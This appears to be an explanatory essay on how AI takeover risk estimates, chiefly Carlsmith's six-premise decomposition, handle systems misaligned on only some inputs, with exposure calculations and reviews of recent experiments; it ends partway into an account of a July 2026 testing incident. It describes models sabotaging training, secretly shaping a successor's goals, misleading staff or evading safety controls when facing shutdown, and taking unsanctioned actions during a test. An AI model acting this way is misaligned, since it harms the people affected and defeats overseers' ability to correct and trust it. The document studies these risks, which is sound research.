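# How to represent AI systems that are misaligned on only some inputs in estimates of power-seeking risk

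## How probability estimates of AI takeover define misalignment

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems permanently take control of the world from humanity, against the intentions of the people who built them. It has never happened, so its probability can't be calculated from past cases. Forecasters can instead ask for an estimate directly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI experts about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model had to give a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. Such estimates are quick to get but hard to argue with, because two people who answer 2% and 20% cannot tell from their answers what they disagree about.

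The alternative is a risk decomposition, an estimate of a catastrophe's probability that multiplies the conditional probabilities of the premises leading to it. With premises numbered in order, the formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

where each factor is the probability of one premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The best-known example for AI takeover comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave numbers because he thought them better than phrases such as "significant risk" for saying what he believed and for letting others disagree usefully. Separating the steps has a use even without numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers no estimate at all, and breaks the risk up so that researchers can investigate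 its component claims one at a time.

### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's premises concern what happens by 2070. They refer to "APS systems" (defined fully below), which are roughly AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand how power would affect those plans. The labels in the table are ones he used later.

| Premise | In plain words | Credence, 2021 | Running product |
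|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet in use are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some APS systems in use meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
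| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises is about 5%. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

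These numbers are one person's estimates from 2021 and 2022 and should not be read as a current forecast. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still treats the premises as a leading formulation of the argument, although he wrote the paper to dispute it.

Breaking a risk estimate into premises can show where forecasters disagree, as it did when Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-term questions) to assign probabilities to the same premises. In October 2023, Carlsmith compared their numbers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their overall estimate was 1% and his was 5%, even though they gave the alignment-difficulty premise 58%, compared with his 40%, and were also higher on timelines (80%) and incentives (90%). Their overall estimate was lower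 because they gave lower probabilities to the later premises, with 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the catastrophe figure because he regarded it as largely a matter of ethics.

In the same exercise, multiplying the superforecasters' median probabilities for each premise gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when they judged the whole chain. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. But critics of the method suspect a bias they call the multiple stage fallacy. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so they underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. People also hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total further.

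Carlsmith responded to this worry by recalculating his estimate with three premises. He kept 65% for timelines, gave 35% to alignment difficulty without first assuming strong incentives, and gave 20% to all the later steps combined. The result was again about 5%, but he did not think this settled much, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that forecasters who use few premises, or none, can overlook how many things have to go wrong together.

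The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a system could escape from a laboratory without anyone choosing to deploy it. The product is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for the missing routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accounts for such routes by adding probabilities as well as multiplying them. If E is a permanent existential outcome and C is a specified catastrophe, the total probability of E is P(E and C) + P(E and not C). The second term includes routes such as gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe.

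None of these corrections changes what would make a premise true. Whether the alignment difficulty premise is true depends on which systems count as misaligned, and Carlsmith uses several definitions to specify this.

### Misaligned behaviour and power-seeking

An APS system has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A text generator that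 writes an excellent business plan on request lacks agentic planning unless it chooses its words to advance some objective.

Carlsmith does not assume that an APS system engages in agentic planning in all circumstances, or that its objectives stay the same from one circumstance to the next. His definition therefore allows for a system that is a scheming planner in one setting and a harmless tool in another.

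Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. A system built to make money on the stock market might lose money because it wrongly expected a share to rise. The designer did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what it was built for, so its behaviour was incompetent, not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour typically looks competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and relies on the intuitive distinction. He also leaves "intended" vague, assuming only that designers generally do not intend lying, theft, resistance to shutdown or harm to people.

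Other writers define misalignment by a system's goals instead of its behaviour. Thorstad points out that a system then counts as misaligned if it places even slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, because that goal is undesirable. He concludes that an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger notion of misalignment, such as an agent that cares far too little about whether humans lose power. Carlsmith instead reaches a stronger notion by asking what kind of misaligned behaviour could threaten the whole future.

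His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may seriously harm people in town B, but the system uses only the power it already has over the grid, and nothing in the example suggests that it would resist if engineers stepped in. If it hacked into outside computers to get better at routing electricity to town A, or fought attempts to take the grid away from it, that would be misaligned power-seeking. This is when problems with an AI's objectives lead it to try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

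Carlsmith expects that an APS system that plans strategically for a bad objective will by default have a reason to seek power on some inputs, because power helps with almost any objective. This is a version of instrumental convergence, and he presents it as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, training might produce a grid controller that plans cleverly for town A but never considers plans that involve seizing anything.

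Thorstad thinks the claim that power is useful for many goals is much weaker than the argument needs. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To conclude that AI agents would disempower humanity, one would have to show that they want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept humanity's ruin to get it. He seems right that usefulness alone does not establish this. The objection lowers the probability of the later premises, perhaps by a lot, but it does not affect the definitions, which depend only on whether a system seeks power in unintended ways and not on why one should expect it to.

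### Alignment relative to a set of inputs

A system's behaviour depends on its inputs, so a definition based on behaviour has to specify which inputs count. Carlsmith calls a system *fully PS-aligned* ("PS" for power-seeking) if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and *practically PS-aligned* if it shows none on any input it will actually receive.

He uses "input" to mean information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt for a language model. Rewriting the model's internal parameters does not count as an input. He compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery. Within that limit, "physically possible" covers even situations that will almost certainly never arise, such as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a lightning bolt all hitting the same bridge in the same millisecond.

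A triggering input is one on which a system behaves in a misaligned way (Carlsmith calls these "bad inputs"); only misaligned power-seeking counts here. Let B be the set of a system's triggering inputs and D the set of inputs it will receive. The system is fully PS-aligned if B is empty, and practically PS-aligned if B and D do not overlap, however large B is. In the Alignment Newsletter's December 2021 summary of the report, a system is correspondingly PS-misaligned if it seeks power in unintended ways on some inputs, and practically PS-misaligned if it actually receives such inputs.

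Carlsmith notes in a footnote that practical PS-alignment is relative to a set of inputs, so a model with the same parameters can be practically PS-aligned in one job and not in another. He regards any system that would seize power in some possible circumstance as a warning sign, but says that people ultimately care about practical PS-alignment, and the alignment-difficulty premise uses that version. This choice accounts for part of the uncertainty behind his 40% estimate. He expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but found practical PS-alignment harder to judge because it depends on how a system's abilities and objectives interact with the circumstances it encounters.

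To satisfy the definition, designers must shape the system so that its objectives do not lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs X, and they and others must keep the inputs it receives inside X. In the notation above, X must contain no member of B and D must lie within X, so D contains no member of B, which is practical PS-alignment. The larger X is, the less anyone has to restrict the inputs, and a fully PS-aligned system needs no such restrictions.

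Designers can enlarge X in several ways. They can give a system objectives that concern only the near future, so that gaining power is useful to it less often, though Carlsmith expects people to want AI for long-term projects as well. A system with narrow skills has fewer opportunities to gain power and is easier to predict. Designers can also restrict a system's circumstances. For example, running it on a computer without internet access rules out certain kinds of hacking, regardless of the system's objectives.

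Keeping the inputs inside X is difficult. Ideally, a system would be used on the same mix of inputs on which people had already watched it behave well. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can come close to this with a strategically aware system. The world changes, partly through the system's own actions. If the system has more influence in use than it had in testing, its inputs also differ, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise the difference and act on it.

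Carlsmith's later work keeps the practical standard in slightly different terms. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean contexts in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it tried. The AI may choose not to, so a dangerous input is not necessarily a triggering one. Carlsmith requires the AI to refrain from going rogue only on the dangerous inputs it will in fact meet, not on every one that someone could devise. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) applies the same test.

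This leaves open how an estimate of takeover risk should account for a system that is safe on most inputs but not on others. The grid controller serves both towns as its designers wished in fair weather, and its flaw appears only in certain storms. An APS system could have a worse flaw that follows the same pattern. It could be safe through millions of customer chats but seek power during a few kinds of long coding task inside the company that built it.

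## What the definition does with a system that misbehaves on only some inputs

A system that stays safe through millions of customer chats but seeks power on a few coding tasks is practically PS-misaligned. One such task is enough for the label to apply, however many chats are safe. The label therefore doesn't distinguish a system that seeks power on one of its ten billion inputs from one that seeks power on all of them.

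People deciding whether to deploy a system rarely know whether it will receive an input that makes it misbehave. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability that the label will turn out to apply, which depends heavily on how much people use the system.

### How exposure changes the label

Take one context, meaning a class of similar inputs such as customer chats. Let p be the system's misbehaviour rate there, the probability that it gives a misaligned response to an input from that context. Let N be its exposure, the number of such inputs it receives over the period of the estimate. The system responds safely to one input with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent of one another, it responds safely to all N with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one misaligned response is the remainder:

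P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), where Np is the expected number of misaligned responses. The table shows the result for a rate of one in a billion.

| Inputs received | Expected misaligned responses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 10 | above 99.99% |

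The model is the same in every row. If its misaligned responses are power-seeking, it is very probably practically PS-aligned when a company deploys it to a small group of testers. If the company then opens it to the public and it receives ten billion inputs, it is almost certainly practically PS-misaligned, even though its parameters haven't changed. To keep the chance of practical PS-misalignment to 1% at that scale, the company would need a misbehaviour rate of about one in a trillion.

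Carlsmith makes a similar point without the formula. He notes that a single decision to deploy a system may add little risk, because the system is unlikely to misbehave or could do only limited harm, but that small risks add up over time and across many actors.

The chance of at least one misaligned response depends on the independence assumption. Suppose the ten billion inputs consist of 10,000 different tasks, which an automated pipeline sends a million times each, and the system always responds to the same task in the same way. The chance of at least one misaligned response then falls to about 0.001%, because there are only 10,000 separate opportunities to hit a trigger. The expected number is still ten, because a task that triggers misbehavior does so all million times it is sent.

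An average rate also doesn't show where the misbehaviour happens. One system might misbehave on one in a billion inputs of every kind. Another might never misbehave in ten billion chats but do so on one in 100,000 of its million coding tasks. Both would average about one misaligned response per billion inputs, and both would almost certainly get the same label. Yet the company could make the second system safe by no longer using it for coding, which would not work for the first.

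More seriously, a capable system may choose when to misbehave. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to do less of what would get them caught as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Such a system might almost never misbehave on ordinary inputs but almost always do so on the few inputs where an attempt to gain power would succeed. Its record on ordinary inputs would be a poor guide to N and p where they matter.

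### Three systems compared

Three invented systems show what the label does and does not distinguish. All of them are APS systems, and the same company runs them.

System A is a coding agent that slightly overvalues finishing quickly. On one task in a hundred, it rents more computing time than its engineers allowed. They notice the charge and cancel it, and A does not resist. System B helps build the company's next model. On one task in 100,000, it secretly alters the training data so that its successor will share its objectives and hide them. System C has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as B, but the company uses it only for customer chats, where it behaves well, and gives it no access to training data.

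| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate on the relevant tasks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposure to those tasks | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Expected misaligned responses | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Stakes of one response | A small bill | Possible loss of control over the next model | None, because it never happens |
| Fully PS-aligned? | No | No | No |
| Practically PS-aligned? | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |

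The comparison works only if A's bad behaviour is power-seeking, because other bad behaviour does not affect the PS labels. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report, gives an example of such behaviour in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Trainers teach a system to avoid violence and to stay away from doors marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training environment has only one such door. In a new building, the system is still non-violent but sometimes walks through fire exits. It is misaligned on some inputs but does not seek power on them, so it could do this every day and still be practically PS-aligned.

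Renting unauthorised computing time does count as power-seeking, because Carlsmith lists getting additional computing resources among his examples. He acknowledges that some misaligned power-seeking is fairly harmless, as in Garfinkel's example of a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still takes instructions from humans. He declines to narrow the category any further, so A belongs in it.

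So A and B get the same label, although one runs up small bills and the other might corrupt every later model. B and C get different labels, although they are the same model. Carlsmith's other label, full PS-alignment, doesn't rank the systems by how dangerous they are either, because all three fail that test.

The different labels for B and C are defensible. If the company never gives C the job that triggers the behaviour, C never corrupts a successor, and an estimate of actual harm should reflect that. But C has its label because of the company's access controls. If a manager moved C to the research team, it would become equivalent to B, and nobody could predict this from C's spotless record with customers.

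Carlsmith expects pressure in that direction. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimps design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimps may cooperate sincerely at first, but as people use them for more purposes, some of them meet opportunities that give them a reason to seize power. This can happen without any change in the chimps' dispositions, because people are putting them in new situations.

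### What the other premises take into account

Practical PS-misalignment is only one step in Carlsmith's argument, so it would be unfair to judge the argument by that label alone. The high-impact failures premise adds a threshold of $1 trillion in total damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the disempowerment premise sets a much higher threshold.

System A falls far short of this threshold. If each of its 10,000 incidents costs the company $100, the total is $1 million, a millionth of the threshold. Each incident would have to cost $100 million for A to reach the threshold alone, whereas B might reach it with a single success. The later premises thus separate A from B by frequency and stakes, meaning the harm that one misaligned response would cause.

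Carlsmith doubted the high-impact failures premise for the same kind of reasons. He gave it a 35% chance of being false, partly because misaligned systems might have limited capabilities and time horizons, which would reduce the damage. He also expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond, and thought companies and governments would have strong incentives to prevent failures costing trillions.

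Frequency also affects the alignment-difficulty premise, which refers to systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". A household robot that often kills cats, for example, will not sell. Carlsmith says he worries less about systems too unreliable to be useful than about those that work well enough to tempt people. He suggests that people might deploy a practically PS-misaligned system because they expect it to seek power "only on rare inputs", expect to contain the behaviour, or expect to profit before it starts.

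A single failure can also matter. Carlsmith compares misaligned power-seeking to an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone. Unlike a plane crash, which does limited damage, an escaped virus spreads and becomes harder to contain. He thinks a building that stores such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, though a bridge need not, because even the small risk of an attack releasing the virus would be too high. The chance of at least one misaligned response is close to what a forecaster most needs to know about a system like B, whose first success might be irreversible, but it is almost irrelevant for A, because the 10,000th incident is as easy to correct as the first.

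### How credences come to depend on the system pictured

The later premises can make up for the coarse label only if forecasters adjust their credences in those premises to match the systems they counted as misaligned. Forecasters can give a credence for the alignment-difficulty premise without specifying those systems, because the premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system and includes no rate of misbehaviour. Someone who gives it 40% has not said whether the misaligned systems would seek power once an hour or once a decade, or what they would do with the power.

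Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the attractive, easily built systems will be seriously misaligned, like B, and a 60% chance that they will be misaligned only in mild ways, like A. In the remaining 10% of cases alignment is not much harder. The forecaster also thinks that serious misalignment would lead to high-impact failures 60% of the time, and mild misalignment never would. Writing 3 for alignment difficulty and 4 for high-impact failures, and taking the first two premises as given, the strict reading of "any input" yields

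P(3) = 30% + 60% = 90%

P(4 | 3) = (30% × 60% + 60% × 0%) / 90% = 20%

and the product is 18%. If the forecaster instead takes the alignment-difficulty premise to be about serious misalignment only, P(3) is 30% and P(4 | 3) is 60%. The product is again 18%. The trouble starts when someone uses one reading for the first number and the other for the second. The result can be as high as 90% × 60% = 54% or as low as 30% × 20% = 6%, with no change in what the person believes about AI.

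Carlsmith concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, because he has not defined the premises precisely. He adds that one person can keep to their own interpretation, and that the overall probability of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous. The example above supports him as long as the person is consistent. But it also weakens one of the main reasons for splitting up the estimate, which was to find out where people disagree, because two forecasters with identical beliefs could report 90% and 30% for the same premise.

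Some superforecasters may have counted mild misalignment, which would explain why their estimates were higher than Carlsmith's on alignment difficulty but much lower on high-impact failures. They may instead have been more confident than Carlsmith that society would respond in time, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the medians alone.

Garfinkel's review is clearer evidence, because he stated how he read the premise. He gave alignment difficulty a 15% probability, but was unsure what counted as PS-misaligned. He thought some instances might be "relatively mild or benign", so he assumed "some minimum level of seriousness". Carlsmith's definition has no such minimum. If Garfinkel had applied it strictly, his 15% would presumably have been higher and his 50% for high-impact failures lower. However, most of his disagreement with Carlsmith is probably about the facts. He doubts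 that flawed objectives usually lead to power-seeking, and thinks that training which consistently penalises violence and coercion could work quite well.

Garfinkel also told Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to judge the high-impact failures and disempowerment premises separately. He did not know what to picture as $1 trillion of damage. It might be a financial crash, a pandemic, the collapse of a valuable corporation or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would require more frightening forms of misalignment than others. A crash caused by a system's reckless trading would be much weaker evidence about the chance of permanent disempowerment than a system's deliberate release of a pathogen. Garfinkel would have preferred to skip the damage threshold and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was ambiguous, and pointed out that AI systems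 might outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage".

At the pessimistic end, Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, replaces Carlsmith's class of systems with AI systems that can reason long and deeply enough to develop things like lethal nanotechnology. He says this substitution might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith. Given the first two premises of the three-premise version (timelines and alignment difficulty), he puts 95% on the third, which covers both the deployment of practically PS-misaligned systems and the resulting existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 20%.

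That 95% would be hard to defend for a class that includes A. It makes more sense for systems that could kill everyone in an afternoon, the sort of ability Soares says he is worried about. He also expects much less competence from governments and AI companies than Carlsmith does, so their estimates would still differ under a shared definition, and the remaining difference would show how much of the current gap comes from disagreement about the world.

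### Retellings that leave out the inputs

The reference to inputs is easy to lose when shortening the argument, and it is missing from Carlsmith's own abstract. In the abstract, the alignment-difficulty premise is a comparison between "aligned" and "misaligned" systems, and the next step is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

Other writers use similar wording. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) states the basic claim that some capable AI systems "will develop goals which are misaligned with human goals", and a second claim that some of these systems will seek power to achieve those goals. One of the review's two routes to misalignment does involve a change of circumstances, in which goals that match the intended ones in training diverge after deployment. But the basic claim still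 treats misalignment as a property of a system, wherever the system is used. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, similarly summarises the argument as saying that agents with a wide variety of goals will be motivated to seek power, and so will disempower humanity.

Short definitions can still mention inputs, as those in the Alignment Newsletter do. Its version of the core argument says that APS systems will be practically PS-misaligned badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe. This specifies how severe the misalignment must be, which the label "practically PS-misaligned" does not.

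Dropping the inputs changes how the three invented systems are classified. If B has misaligned goals, so does C, because they have the same weights and moving the model to a customer-service job does not give it new goals. A becomes a borderline case. Its goals roughly match what its designers want, but it puts a little too much weight on finishing, so readers might disagree about whether its goals are misaligned.

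The wording also affects how much good behavior counts as evidence. If the premise is read as being about a system's goals in general, a million well-behaved chats could reasonably count against it. They count for much less under Carlsmith's definition, because a system that misbehaves on one chat in a billion has a 99.9% chance of getting through a million chats without a misaligned response, and almost no chance of getting through ten billion.

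## What experiments show about misalignment that depends on the input

Some real language models behave well on most inputs and badly on a few, and by late 2026 researchers had a fair amount of evidence about when this happens. In some experiments, researchers deliberately train a model on bad examples and then look for the inputs that bring out the bad behaviour. This can show that a pattern is possible, but not how common it is in products. Other experiments test models that companies already sell. Many experiments grade only answers to questions, and a nasty answer about how to get rich is not an attempt to gain power. Tests in which a model can act, by sending messages or running code, come closer to the behaviour that Carlsmith's labels describe.

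### Misalignment that survives behind a cue

In 2025, a group led by Jan Betley fine-tuned a language model (gave it further training) on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To reduce it, they have proposed mixing good examples in with the bad ones or training the model on good examples afterwards. They have also proposed inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to behave badly in general.

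Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested all three remedies. They asked the eight open-ended questions from the original work, such as how to make a quick buck, then asked them again with a cue from the training data in the prompt. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used other language models to judge which were misaligned. "Conditional misalignment" is their name for context-dependent misalignment, which appears only when such cues are present.

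In one test of dilution, they generated 3,000 fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient and 3,000 harmless recipes without fish. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures containing 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to the ordinary questions after training on any of the mixtures. The researchers then changed a few words in the questions so that they involved the sea, seafood or fishing. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

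None of those questions is a request for a recipe, so the bad behaviour had spread well beyond the training data, but only to prompts about fish or the sea. The same model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer who ran only the usual checks would have found nothing wrong.

In another test, the cue was an instruction about the answer's format. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions. They then asked the models the eight questions with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) telling them to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string.

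| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no instruction | GPT-4o, code-like instruction | GPT-4.1, no instruction | GPT-4.1, code-like instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Each rate is an average over at least 2,400 answers, covering the eight questions and at least three separately trained models. For GPT-4o, the instruction mattered far more than the amount of bad data. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% added less than three percentage points to the rate, while adding the instruction, which asked for nothing harmful, multiplied it by more than fifty.

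These averages hide large differences between questions. The overall rate under the code-like instruction rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions, including one in which the user offers to grant the model a single wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check that this wasn't noise, the researchers trained six models instead of three at some of the mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. Training on a larger share of insecure code can therefore make a model safer on a particular question even when it makes the model less safe on average.

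Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. Under the code-like instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave none. An estimate should count this as a large improvement, though a rate of 0.41% would still mean about 4,100 misaligned answers in a million such prompts. In one of the models, the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. If they all came from those two, an average of 0.41% would mean a rate of about 1.6% on those two and zero on the other six.

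Inoculation prompting can turn an instruction used in training into a trigger for misaligned behavior. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 examples of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, together with about 3,000 harmless examples. During training, a system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The researchers trained ten such models and asked each one its name in the same format. Without a system prompt, four never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the inoculation. When the researchers restored the training system prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

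Other instructions also worked as triggers. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters produced a substantial rate of Hitler answers. A tester who chose prompts by their meaning would probably have listed that instruction as safe. Telling the models to be funny when role-playing produced no Hitler answers in some models and 90% in others, although the models differed only in the random seed used in training. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, harmless instructions, such as one to be truthful, also led to misaligned answers. They did not do so in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

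Companies may see milder effects because they often train a model on its own output instead of another model's. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this using false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself, the harmless and opposite versions of the training instruction no longer triggered misaligned answers. With the exact instruction, 11.6% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on its own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in the smaller Qwen3-32B.

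Fine-tuning on acceptable answers can also cause misalignment. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 questions with acceptable answers, for instance about selecting animals by sex in farm breeding. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about equality between men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after it. When the training examples recommended keeping and sharing research data, misaligned answers about the privacy of app users rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

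The general questions from the work on emergent misalignment would not have revealed either problem, since no model gave misaligned answers to more than 2% of them. Mixing in general safety examples, up to four times as many as the original training data, did not reliably help. Adding examples from the affected subject did help, but a developer has to know which subject that is. The measured rates are weak evidence of how often products would give misaligned answers, because Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions to resemble the training data. Rewording the questions lowered the rates, but not to their levels before that training.

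### When models can act

These models only answered questions. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, gave their models more room to act. After they had a model learn to cheat on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training, it began to misbehave much more widely, including by attempting sabotage. They then trained it further on human feedback, using ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions over several steps.

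This is close to the invented systems B and C, which share the same weights and differ only in their jobs. It also shows how the difference can arise by accident, because safety training on chats mostly improves behavior in chats. But the researchers deliberately introduced the cheating by giving the model information about how to do it, so a forecaster can't use the experiment to estimate how many commercial models have the same split.

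In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten production models without any special training. They drew on the "fraud triangle" from criminology, in which people commit fraud when they face pressure, see an opportunity and can justify it to themselves. In each of their 35 scenarios, an agent works through two or three simple office tasks, such as reading emails and drafting documents. As it works, it discovers a threat, such as its own planned shutdown or the loss of access to data, and an opportunity to respond harmfully, such as by misleading the staff or getting around a safety control. Nobody asks it to misbehave. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on each model (875 runs per model), then repeated the test without the threat, without the opportunity and without either.

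| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
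| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A model's behaviour during routine work is a poor predictor of its behaviour under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each misbehaved in 0.3% of the runs with neither a threat nor an opportunity, but when both were present, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.5%. Adding a threat to an opportunity also affected models differently. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved much more often than with an opportunity alone, while GPT-5.4 mini and nano misbehaved slightly less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly misbehaved in any condition, so a model's behaviour need not depend strongly on context, at least in these scenarios.

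Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of misalignment does not occur spontaneously. That is slightly too strong a conclusion to draw from 875 runs, since a model that misbehaved once in 1,000 runs would have about a 42% chance of not misbehaving in any of them. The smallest rates also depend heavily on the judge, because 0.3% is only three runs out of 875. The judge was a language model that agreed well with a human expert overall but sometimes misclassified neutral phrases as malicious.

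High figures such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62.1% combine harmful opportunities that would count as power-seeking, such as gaining unauthorised access or influencing how a successor is trained, with others that often would not, such as gaming a performance measure. A forecaster would need the results for each kind of opportunity to get a rate of misaligned power-seeking. The researchers also put a temptation into every scenario, so the table does not show how often real office work contains one.

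### The July 2026 incident and its replays

The most detailed evidence about what a production model did outside a simulation comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

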